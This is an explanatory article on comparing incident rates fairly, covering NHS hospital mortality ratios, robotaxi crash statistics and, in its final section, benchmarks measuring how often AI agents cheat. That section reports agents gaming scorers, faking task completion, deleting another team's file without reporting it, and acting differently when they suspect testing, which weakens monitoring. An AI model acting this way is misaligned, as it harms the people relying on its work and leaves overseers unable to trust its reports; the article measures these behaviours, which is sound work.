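Trusts with high ratios usually blame differences in coding, the recording of diagnoses in standard categories. More than half of the trusts that did badly on the new indicator blamed coding, according to HSJ's *Trusts blame high SHMIs on poor coding*. Eastern Daily Press' *Norfolk hospital disputes data showing it is one of country's deadliest NHS* (2026) reports about 1,600 deaths at the Queen Elizabeth Hospital in King's Lynn against 1,255 expected, a ratio of about 1.27. The hospital's medical director said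 a coding backlog had made patients look less ill than they were.

This explanation is plausible. The NHS puts patients without a valid main diagnosis into a separate group, and the model for that group doesn't adjust for other illnesses. A dying cancer patient whose notes nobody has coded therefore adds far too little to the expected deaths. The May edition of NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) lists the King's Lynn trust among 16 trusts with a high percentage of invalid diagnosis codes. But a hospital can have both bad records and bad care. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, issued the trust with a warning notice on 11 May over safe care and treatment, medicines and governance, according to its page *The Queen Elizabeth Hospital* (2026).

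The best-known example is Mid Staffordshire, a trust whose failings led to a public inquiry. Its mortality ratio on an older indicator was 127, or 27% above average. Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?* recounts that six witnesses from the trust told the inquiry that data-recording problems would explain the figure. Digital Health's *Indicators and placards* (2013) describes a long argument over data quality while the regulator already knew that the trust was an outlier. A coding problem is therefore a reason to check patients' notes promptly rather than wait for better data.

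Even perfect coding would miss some differences between patients. NHS Digital's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI) is updated* states that the models cannot account for whether a trust's patients are more seriously ill than others with the same condition. Changes in which patients are included can also affect the results. Some trusts have moved same-day emergency patients to another dataset, and NHS England warns that this may raise their SHMI, probably because the remaining patients are sicker than the model assumes. An AI deployer that stopped logging short, harmless chats could look worse for the same reason.

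### Two AI deployers and one benchmark

Suppose the benchmark is 10 incidents per million uses. Deployer A has 20 incidents in 1 million uses, and deployer B has 1,200 in 100 million. Both record every incident, and their users are alike.

| | Deployer A | Deployer B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed incidents | 20 | 1,200 |
| Expected incidents | 10 | 1,000 |
| Ratio to benchmark | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 1.2–3.1 | 1.13–1.27 |
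| Z-score, Poisson | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Z-score with τ = 10% | 3.0 | 1.9 |

The intervals show which ratios are compatible with each deployer's count if incidents follow the Poisson model. They are drawn around the deployer's own result, whereas control limits are drawn around the benchmark. A's count of 20 is compatible with a true average between 12.2 and 30.9, and dividing by the 10 expected incidents gives a ratio between 1.2 and 3.1. Both deployers' intervals lie wholly above 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation for either record.

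B's Poisson Z-score is twice A's, although its system causes fewer incidents per use, which is the same size effect as in EuroMOMO's scores. But if ordinary deployers typically differ from the benchmark by 10% (τ = 10%), B's excess is only about twice the usual difference, and its score falls to 1.9, just inside the 95% limits. A's score hardly changes. A scores higher than B once τ exceeds about 5.6%.

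Nobody can estimate τ from two deployers. The NHS has 118 trusts, but there are far fewer large chatbot companies, so any estimate for them would be rough. The benchmark is also a problem, because one AI company might be large enough to set the average by itself, whereas no hospital trust is large enough to set the English average. If an analyst used the average of A and B instead of an outside figure, the benchmark would be 12.1 incidents per million, which is almost entirely B's own rate. B's ratio would then be 0.99 and A's 1.66.

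A regulator also has to decide whether it mainly wants to reduce the risk per use, which is higher for A's users, or the number of incidents above the benchmark, which is 200 for B and only 10 for A.

### Shrinkage

Control limits help to decide whom to investigate. To estimate how dangerous each deployer really is, statisticians often pull its ratio towards the average, and pull hardest where there is least data. This is shrinkage, and a simple version is

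(observed + a) ÷ (expected + a)

The formula adds *a* to both the observed and expected incident counts, as though each deployer had also been through a period in which it performed exactly at the benchmark. For A, which has 10 expected incidents, setting *a* to 10 gives its own record and the benchmark equal weight. With *a* = 100, A's record gets only 9% of the weight, while B's still gets 91%.

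| | Deployer A | Deployer B |
|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| a = 10 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| a = 100 | 1.09 | 1.18 |

A ranks worse than B when a = 10 and better when a = 100. The value of a reflects how much the analyst thinks deployers differ. It corresponds to 1/τ², so a = 10 means true ratios typically differ from the benchmark by 32%, and a = 100 means 10%. The order changes at a = 42, or a typical difference of about 15%. Having 20 incidents where 10 were expected is probably in large part bad luck if deployers are nearly all alike, but is more likely a sign of a bad system if they differ widely.

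British maternity statistics use estimates of this kind. ESNEFT's *Learning from Deaths* (2026), a board paper from the East Suffolk and North Essex trust, reports that deaths of newborn babies rose from 5 in 2023 to 11 in 2024. It gives a "stabilised" rate of 1.29 per 1,000 live births for 2024, against 1.04 for similar trusts. Stabilising generally means shrinking a rate to allow for small numbers. Although the count more than doubled, the stabilised rate was only 24% above that of similar trusts. It was still outside the expected range, and the paper goes on to discuss the causes of the deaths and the lessons for care.

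Shrinkage can hide small deployers that perform badly. If A's system really is twice as harmful as the benchmark, an estimate of 1.09 is badly wrong and understates the risk to A's users. A market with hundreds of small, careless deployers could look almost normal. But without shrinkage, deployers that are no worse than the benchmark can look dangerous. Among 300 deployers that exactly meet the benchmark and have 10 expected incidents each, about one will record 20 or more by chance, and a league table would rank it last.

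The protection also weakens as data accumulate. If A eventually records 200 incidents in 10 million uses, its estimate with a = 100 rises from 1.09 to 1.50. Until then, a regulator can use the unshrunk Z-score to decide whether to investigate. A's score of 3.0 would justify an investigation even with τ at 10%.

An analyst can also shrink small deployers towards the average of their own group. If small deployers as a group have 1.8 times the benchmark rate, pulling A towards 1.0 is too generous. Pulling it towards 1.8 instead, with a = 100, gives 1.82. Spiegelhalter left open whether hospitals would understand and accept shrunken estimates. AI companies might accept them too readily, since a large value of a makes a small company with a bad record look better. The regulator should therefore choose a before seeing the results.

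## Robotaxi crashes: companies with known mileage

Crashes involving robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recently tripled in Los Angeles, while the company's crash rate per mile there fell. Enrico (2026) explains in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that the fleet had grown. Anyone can check this because Waymo publishes its mileage. Santoro calls self-driving cars the one field of AI where the denominator problem largely does not exist.

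NHTSA doesn't collect fleet mileage, so outsiders mostly depend on what each company chooses to publish. Even when the mileage is known, the result depends on which crashes and miles an analyst counts, and on which human drivers serve as the benchmark.

### Mileage and crashes in late 2026

Waymo's public data hub covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The hub's crash rates imply 183 crashes with a reported injury and 3 with a serious injury or death.

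Tesla publishes mileage totals only occasionally. In its robotaxi service's first months, each car had an employee on board as a safety monitor. Electrek (2026) cites a one-time filing of about 500,000 miles through November 2025, while Fortune (2026) gives about 700,000 for the same period. Nine crashes had happened by then, so the rate was either 18 or 13 crashes per million miles, depending on which mileage figure is used. For mid-January, both outlets use an estimate of about 800,000 miles.

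Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Its driverless cars had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometres, or about 2 million miles, by the end of September, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a report on Tesla's quarterly results. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, counts the crashes in NHTSA's data:

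| | Period | Miles | Reported crashes | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | to June 2026 | 271.3 million | not separately available | 183 |
| Tesla, driverless | January to September 2026 | about 2 million | 24 | 1 |
| Tesla, with safety monitor | since July 2025 | about 0.8 million by mid-January | 19, of which 14 by mid-January | 2 |

Motorhead gives only a combined total for Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, of more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021, so Zoox's rate can't be calculated from it. The total gives a rough upper limit for Waymo. If all 2,700 crashes had happened in Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, its rate would be about 10 per million miles, so the true rate is probably lower. Tesla's driverless rate is 12 per million miles, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 17.9. Waymo probably does better on this measure, but the gap could be small.

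Tesla's robotaxi mileage appears to have grown faster than its crashes, although Motorhead writes the opposite. Tesla had 3 crashes a month from May to July, 9 in August and 6 in September. It reported 380,000 driverless miles on 22 July, and with steady growth it would have reached about 500,000 by the end of that month. That makes 9 crashes in the first 500,000 miles, or 18 per million, and 15 in the next 1.5 million, or 10 per million. With so few crashes the fall could be chance, but these figures give no sign that the driverless cars became more dangerous.

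### One large fleet and one small one

Injury crashes allow a better comparison than all reported crashes because companies and police forces are less likely to disagree about whether one happened. The expected numbers in the next table are based on Waymo's human benchmarks of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for its five areas combined and 3.25 for Austin. The Austin figure is only a rough guide for Tesla because it reflects the parts of the city where Waymo drives.

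| | Waymo | Tesla, driverless |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 183 | 1 |
| Rate per million miles | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 95% interval for the rate | 0.58–0.78 | 0.01–2.8 |
| Expected at the human rate | 1,024 | 6.5 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Z-score, Poisson | −26 | −2.2 |

Tesla looks 183 times better than Waymo by raw count and slightly better by rate. Waymo looks far better by Z-score, since a more negative score means stronger evidence of fewer crashes than expected. Most of the gap in Z-scores comes from size, as with EuroMOMO's countries. At the same rate over 271 million miles, Tesla would score about −25.

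The intervals are still too wide to show which company's cars injure people less often per mile. Tesla's true rate could be a small fraction of Waymo's or four times as high. One more injury crash would double Tesla's rate to 1.0 per million miles, above Waymo's. It would also widen the interval to 0.12–3.6, which includes the human benchmark of 3.25, so the evidence that Tesla's driverless cars are safer than an average driver depends on a single event.

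Waymo's early data also included too few crashes to give a precise rate. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million miles to October 2023. That rate was based on 3 crashes and had an interval from 0.09 to 1.2. The rate is now 0.67, which is well within that interval, so the increase doesn't show that the cars have become worse.

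A long record has a different drawback, which is that it combines old software with new. An example on Waymo's hub uses an earlier total of 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The current total is about 80 in 271.3 million miles, or 0.29 per million. The 200 million miles in between therefore had about 46 such crashes, or 0.23 per million, about half the earlier rate. Some of the improvement may come from expansion into easier streets, but the cumulative rate probably overstates the present risk.

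### The rule of three

A small fleet may have no crashes of a given kind even if its true rate is well above zero. Under the rule of three, if a fleet has no such crashes in n miles, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n per mile.

The rule follows from the chance of seeing nothing. If each mile carries a small risk p, the chance of n miles without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np). The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

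e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

With any higher risk, a spotless record would have happened less than one time in twenty.

Compton (2026) reports in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* that Tesla's AI chief described more than 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents" on the company's July 2026 earnings call. NHTSA's data already contained several driverless crashes, so the claim depends on what "notable" means. If a notable incident is one in which someone was hurt, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 0.38 million, or 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, more than twice the human benchmark for Austin. A fleet with the same injury-crash rate as Austin's human drivers would average 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and would have none about 29% of the time. Tesla would have needed about 920,000 miles without an injury crash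 to put the upper bound below the human rate.

Waymo has had no crash with a serious injury in three of its cities, and the hub gives each of them a reduction of 100%. The rule of three shows how different the evidence is:

| | Miles | Expected at the human rate | Upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
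| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars are clearly less likely than human drivers to be in such a crash. In Atlanta, cars no safer than human drivers would have had no such crashes about 15% of the time. Austin is borderline. The one-sided limit from the rule of three is below the benchmark there, but the upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval, about 3.7/n, is roughly equal to it.

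The rule also assumes that nobody chose the stopping point after seeing the results, but a company can announce a clean record while it lasts and say nothing once it ends. Zero counts also tend not to last. An early study by the insurer Swiss Re found no bodily injury claims against Waymo in 3.8 million miles, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.8 per million miles. A later study covering 25 million miles put the reduction in these claims at 92%, down from 100%.

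### Which events count as crashes

Robotaxi companies have to report contacts that most human drivers would never mention to the police. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes Tesla crashes that include hitting a pothole at 5 mph and touching an SUV at 0.4 mph. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

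This makes newspaper comparisons with human drivers unreliable. Fortune compares the 14 crashes in the Tesla robotaxis' first 800,000 miles with two benchmarks. According to Tesla's own safety report, the average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which means the robotaxis crash four times as often. According to NHTSA data, the average is supposedly one crash every 500,000 miles, which means they crash almost nine times as often.

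The larger figure probably uses the wrong unit. According to Waymo's hub, the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or close to one every 500,000 miles. But this rate counts a crash between two human drivers only once. Counting each vehicle involved gives a driver's rate of 3.3 crashes per million miles. That is the right rate to compare with a robotaxi company's record, which counts each of its vehicles that crashes.

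Many human crashes also never reach the police. The hub gives the unreported share of property-damage crashes as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. Using 60% for all crashes gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

| Human benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 crashes relative to this |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crash per 500,000 miles | 2.0 | 1.6 | 8.8 times |
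| Vehicles in police-reported crashes | 3.3 | 2.6 | 5.3 times |
| Minor collisions, from Tesla's report | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.0 times |
| Vehicles in crashes, if 60% go unreported | 8.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 times |

Tesla's monitored robotaxis do worse than the human average on every line, but a factor of two is a very different finding from a factor of nine. Even the last line may overstate the gap, because the national average includes motorways and quiet rural roads, while the robotaxis drove in a city.

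Leaving out robotaxi crashes that were somebody else's fault would create a new mismatch, because the human benchmarks include drivers who were hit while waiting at a red light. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) reports two crashes between mid-June and mid-July, and in both another driver hit a stationary Tesla. It's reasonable to mention this, but an analyst has to remove such crashes from both the robotaxi and human counts or from neither. Waymo keeps them in both. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was properly parked, because police data don't count such vehicles either.

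In five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, a remote operator had taken over, and in most of those the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself, according to Motorhead. An analyst studying the whole service should include these crashes, but one studying only the software might leave them out. Loynds adds that every takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports would not include takeovers that went well. Judging remote driving would require the total number of takeovers.

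The reporting rules can also change. NHTSA amended its order in June 2025, according to Waymo's release notes (2025), so a change in a company's count around that date may be due to the new rules rather than its driving.

Some harm falls outside the reporting rules. The Verge Today (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and points out that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones. Its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes, but speeding past schools is dangerous even when no one is hit. Crashes per mile measure neither problem, even with good mileage data.

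### Which miles count

Crash risk varies greatly from place to place. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates are 0.67 and 0.56, which are 90% and 71% below those benchmarks. If its San Francisco rate were compared with the Phoenix benchmark, the reduction would be only 66%.

The hub also adjusts for location within cities. It divides each area into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles Waymo drives there, much as the NHS works out a hospital's expected deaths from its mix of patients. It leaves motorways out of the benchmark because Waymo doesn't yet have enough motorway miles for a comparison. It can't adjust for time of day, since the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo does more of its driving then than human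 drivers do, the benchmark is too low and Waymo looks worse than it should.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, but that nearly half of its miles there are now driven without a passenger. These empty miles affect the comparison.

An empty car has no occupants to injure. Waymo accepts that this explains part of its low injury rate, but argues that it can't explain most of it, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment is also 82%. This is a good argument, and the 93% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians supports it.

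Empty miles also matter for the choice of unit, because a robotaxi may drive twenty miles to carry a passenger ten. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty, its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become 1.35 per million miles of passenger travel. Against the same human benchmark, the reduction would shrink from 82% to 64%. The passenger-mile rate is more relevant to a city that wants to know what happens when people take robotaxis instead of driving their own cars. It is too harsh on Waymo in a comparison with human taxis, which also drive around empty, but there are no public data on crashes and mileage for human taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

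Where Waymo replaces human driving, it could drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile before injury crashes increased, but every mile it carries people who would otherwise have walked or taken a train adds some risk. It is therefore not quite right to claim, as the hub does, that Waymo would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before it caused a net increase in crashes.

Crashes can also be counted per trip. Suppose two services both have one injury crash per million miles, and an average trip takes 5 miles of driving at the first and 10 at the second, including miles driven empty. The first then has 5 injury crashes per million trips and the second has 10. This difference doesn't matter to a passenger choosing between them for the same trip, because it comes from the length of other people's trips. Total miles are the natural unit for other road users, who are exposed to the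 cars whether or not anyone is inside.

### The human driver as a baseline

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is a sensible baseline for a transport authority that wants to know what would happen if robotaxis replaced today's drivers, but it sets a lower standard than a comparison with careful drivers would.

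The hub's reductions use methods from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. One of these covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, as eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* summarises. Other comparisons use different benchmarks:

| Measure | Benchmark | Miles | Difference |
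|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Police-reported crashes | 271.3 million | −95% |
| Any injury | Police-reported crashes, corrected for unreported ones | 271.3 million | −82% |
| Any injury | The same without the correction | 271.3 million | −74% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | Police-reported crashes, no correction | 271.3 million | −82% |
| Injury claims | All insured vehicles | 25 million | −92% |
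| Injury claims | Vehicles from model years 2018–2021 | 25 million | −90% |
| Crashes in an independent study | Human drivers | about 50 million | −68% |

Waymo's researchers raise the human rate to correct for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so they divide the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, or 3.8 times Waymo's rate instead of 5.6 times. Some correction is fair, because Waymo has to report every injury it knows of. But 32% is a national estimate, and according to the hub itself, the share may differ between cities. The airbag results show an equally large reduction without such an estimate, so whether Waymo is safer doesn't depend on the correction.

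The insurance study shows how much a stricter baseline might matter. Its two reductions imply that drivers of newer cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims per mile than insured drivers overall, yet comparing Waymo with them changed its result by only two percentage points.

Waymo also has a model of a better driver, called "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" (NIEON), who is sober and always watching the road. The model is somewhat like the low-quantile baseline for deaths, since it removes the bad episodes from the expected level. Waymo uses it to test how well its system avoids collisions in particular situations. Waymo has no crash rate per mile for such a driver, because most people are in that state only some of the time and nobody knows how many miles they drive in it.

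If impaired or distracted driving makes up a share m of miles and a share s of crashes, the crash rate for the remaining driving is the average rate multiplied by (1 − s) ÷ (1 − m). For example, if 10% of miles accounted for 40% of injury crashes, the rate for attentive drivers would be two-thirds of the average, or about 2.5 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 73%. Attentive drivers would match Waymo only if that 10% of miles accounted for 84% of all injury crashes. So Waymo's cars probably have fewer injury crashes per mile than attentive drivers do, though the reduction is smaller than 82%.

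Evidence from simulations warrants more caution. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their system in place of each human driver. It avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. But the set contained only crashes that human drivers had failed to avoid, so the simulations can't show what new kinds of crash the system might cause in situations people handle easily.

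Critics have mostly questioned the size of Waymo's advantage. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, calls the results promising but dependent on the method. The headline's 841 is how many fewer injury crashes Waymo had than the human benchmark, so it will grow with Waymo's mileage even if the cars never improve.

The independent study, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Waymo's rate in the study is almost twice its injury rate on the hub, so the study probably includes milder crashes, for which Waymo's advantage over human drivers may be smaller. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) names Austin as the exception. Waymo's hub reports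 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin than the benchmark, but this is based on only 11 crashes. Both findings may be right if Waymo's cars in Austin have many minor collisions and few serious ones.

The advantage also varies with the type of crash. Waymo's rate of injury crashes at intersections is 96% below the human benchmark, but its rate of rear-end injury crashes is only 48% below, and these make up about half of its injury crashes. A careful driver can do little about being hit from behind. Even if robotaxis provoke some of these crashes by stopping unexpectedly, as some people worry, the rate is still below the human level.

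### Supervised driver assistance

Tesla also sells private owners a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which requires the person in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA collects reports of these cars' crashes under the same order as robotaxi crashes, but the two don't belong in one total. Motorhead counted 950 crashes in the first nine months of 2026 in which an airbag deployed and a Tesla driver-assistance system was in use. Waymo's driverless cars have had about 80 airbag crashes in their whole history. Tesla has 1.74 million FSD subscriptions, and its private cars drive far more miles than any robotaxi fleet.

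Even a correct crash rate for FSD would measure the driver and the software together. If the software makes a dangerous mistake and the driver brakes in time, no crash appears in the data, so the rate could be low even if the software would be unsafe on its own. The same problem applies to robotaxis with a safety monitor. Four of the eight Cybercab crashes that Loynds describes involved cars under human supervision, so the total combines two kinds of driving. Tesla's driverless robotaxis have so far had a lower crash rate than its monitored ones, 12 per million miles against 17.5. The monitors are unlikely to have made the cars more dangerous. The software may have improved over time, or the difference may be chance.

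Tesla advertises that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. In June 2026 a US senator wrote to NHTSA that the company's safety data had "serious statistical problems" (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Any such comparison has to account for the mix of roads. City streets made up 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's report of November 2025 and 42% in that of October 2026. If there were 3 crashes per million miles in the city and 1 on motorways, this shift would raise the overall rate from 1.72 to 1.84, or by 7%, although neither kind of driving had become more dangerous.

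Crashes with an airbag deployment rose by 186% on city streets and 160% on motorways compared with the same months of 2025, while FSD subscriptions rose by only 67%. This is some evidence for Motorhead's view that the supervised system's record has worsened. But subscriptions are a poor measure of exposure, because owners may now use the system for more of each journey. Tesla could settle the question by publishing monthly miles and crashes for each type of road, using the same definition of a crash throughout.

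## Cheating by AI agents: equal numbers of test runs

Tesla's driverless robotaxis had driven too few miles for a precise comparison with Waymo's, and only more driving could change that. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, are easier to compare because a tester can give each one the same tasks the same number of times. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published a test of this kind, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has scored 20 models so far.

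### What the tracker counts

Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, because the agent earns a good score without doing the job properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes three forms: interfering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of a task while seeming to complete it, and overstepping a limit. One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

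The scenarios come from 11 environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. If each scenario had only one variant, each model would have 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%, which is not a multiple of 0.8%, so some scenarios probably have more than one variant.

Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. Assuming the same for other models, a standard formula for proportions (Wilson's) gives these rough intervals:

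| | Developer | Runs with cheating | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 0.2–4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 1.9–8.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 4.5–13.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 43–59% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 55–70% |

Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly cheat more often on this test than the other three. But chance could explain why Fable came out ahead of Neon and behind Astra.

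### A common test as standardisation

A common test does for AI models much what age standardisation does for death rates, except that the tester creates the common mix of tasks instead of calculating it afterwards. If r₁ is the share of runs in which a model cheats in the first scenario, r₂ the share in the second, and so on, then

score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₅) ÷ 25

Two models that behave identically in every scenario therefore get the same score, apart from chance. This was not true of the hospital ratios, which depended on each hospital's own patients. Gray Swan can also run an unpopular model as often as a popular one, so no model has an unstable rate like a small hospital's.

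The test also removes most differences in reporting, because the tester examines every run by the same rules and no user has to notice the cheating and complain. Some differences can remain, though. If one model's cheating is harder to recognise than another's, its score will be too low by comparison. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the cheating rates from its own tests as lower bounds, since its monitor may miss some cases. Detection may also be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from tests of models before release, that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. Detectors can also raise false alarms. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used an automatic detector whose flags were right only 78% of the time in the first experiment, although a revision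 raised this to at least 99%.

Testers also have to agree on what to divide by. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on a set of cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the runs that passed. On average, the models passed 26.1% of all runs without cheating and another 15.4% by cheating. The same cheats therefore give a rate of 37% of passing runs or 15% of all runs. Earlier audits of the same tasks found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The choice of denominator can explain only a small part of the gap between those rates and Kouremetis's.

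Even when models are tested on the same tasks, their ranking can depend on how those tasks are weighted. Gray Swan gives each of its 25 scenarios equal weight. Suppose one model cheats in 2% of routine tasks and 30% of very hard ones, while another cheats in 6% and 14%. If a test gives both kinds equal weight, the first model's overall cheating rate is 16% and the second's is 10%. But if 95% of a deployer's tasks are routine, the rates in use are 3.4% and 6.4%, and the first model is the safer choice.

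Real results also depend on the tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same score on Gray Swan's test, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating rates of about 10% for Fable and 30% for Opus on another set of tasks. Nearly all of Fable's cheating there came from two environments, so a deployer whose work resembles those two would see far more cheating than the average suggests, and most other deployers would see almost none. Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, which are more useful to a deployer than the overall score.

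### From a test rate to expected incidents

A test with equal numbers of runs removes the effect of scale, but the number of people who come to harm depends on scale. To estimate how many incidents a model will cause, an analyst has to put exposure back in:

expected incidents = number of tasks × cheating rate

Here every instance of cheating counts as an incident. Consider two hypothetical models, one widely used and the other not:

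| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating rate | 1% | 50% |
| Tasks performed | 100 million | 1 million |
| Expected incidents | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

Model C causes twice as many incidents, even though it is fifty times less likely to cheat on a given task. A company choosing a model for its own work needs the cheating rate per task, because other customers' tasks don't affect its risk. A regulator that wants to know where most of the cheating happens needs the expected number of incidents.

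The regulator cannot decide what to do from either figure alone. Halving Model C's rate would prevent 500,000 incidents. Moving all of Model D's tasks to Model C would prevent almost as many, 490,000, because Model C would still cheat on 10,000 of them. Persuading the users of a small, bad product to switch may also be easier than halving a rate that is already low.

A total projected from a low rate in a small test is also very uncertain. Astra's interval of 0.2% to 4.1% implies between 200,000 and 4.1 million incidents in 100 million tasks. The total also counts all cheating equally, whether an agent skips a minor check or destroys another team's work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about agents and sorts them with an AI classifier. Of its 3,607 reports, 217 concern reward hacking. The classifier rated 41% of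 all the reports as negligible and 3.4% as severe. We can't calculate a rate from these reports because nobody knows how many tasks the agents performed, but they suggest that serious harm is a small part of what users complain about.

### Why the rate may differ in use

Gray Swan's researchers wrote their scenarios to find out whether agents cheat, rather than sampling them at random from the tasks people give to agents. The scenarios therefore probably contain more opportunities for cheating than ordinary work does. If one real task in twenty offered such an opportunity, a model that cheats in 50% of test runs would cheat in 2.5% of real tasks. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how realistic they are.

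The rate also depends on how a deployer sets up the agent. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes that made the environments harder to exploit cut cheating by 88%, or 5.7 percentage points. In Kouremetis's study, instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more. Two deployers of the same model can therefore have very different rates, but the tracker gives only one rate per model. A comparison of deployers would have to test each company's finished product, including its instructions and safeguards.

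Models also often suspect they are being tested, but this matters for the comparison only if it changes what they do. In its own audit, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from its model Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

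In a small experiment by peralice, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment designed to tempt models. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. These results, which peralice calls very tentative, suggest that no single correction would work for all models. If Fable 5.2 had recognised every Gray Swan scenario as a test and cut its cheating by the same factor, its 4.1% would correspond to about 20% in ordinary use, more than Neon's 8.0%.

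Tempting scenarios tend to make the cheating rate in tests too high, and agents' suspicion that they are being tested probably makes it too low. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger, so the expected number of incidents is best read as a rough illustration.

### When incidents are not independent

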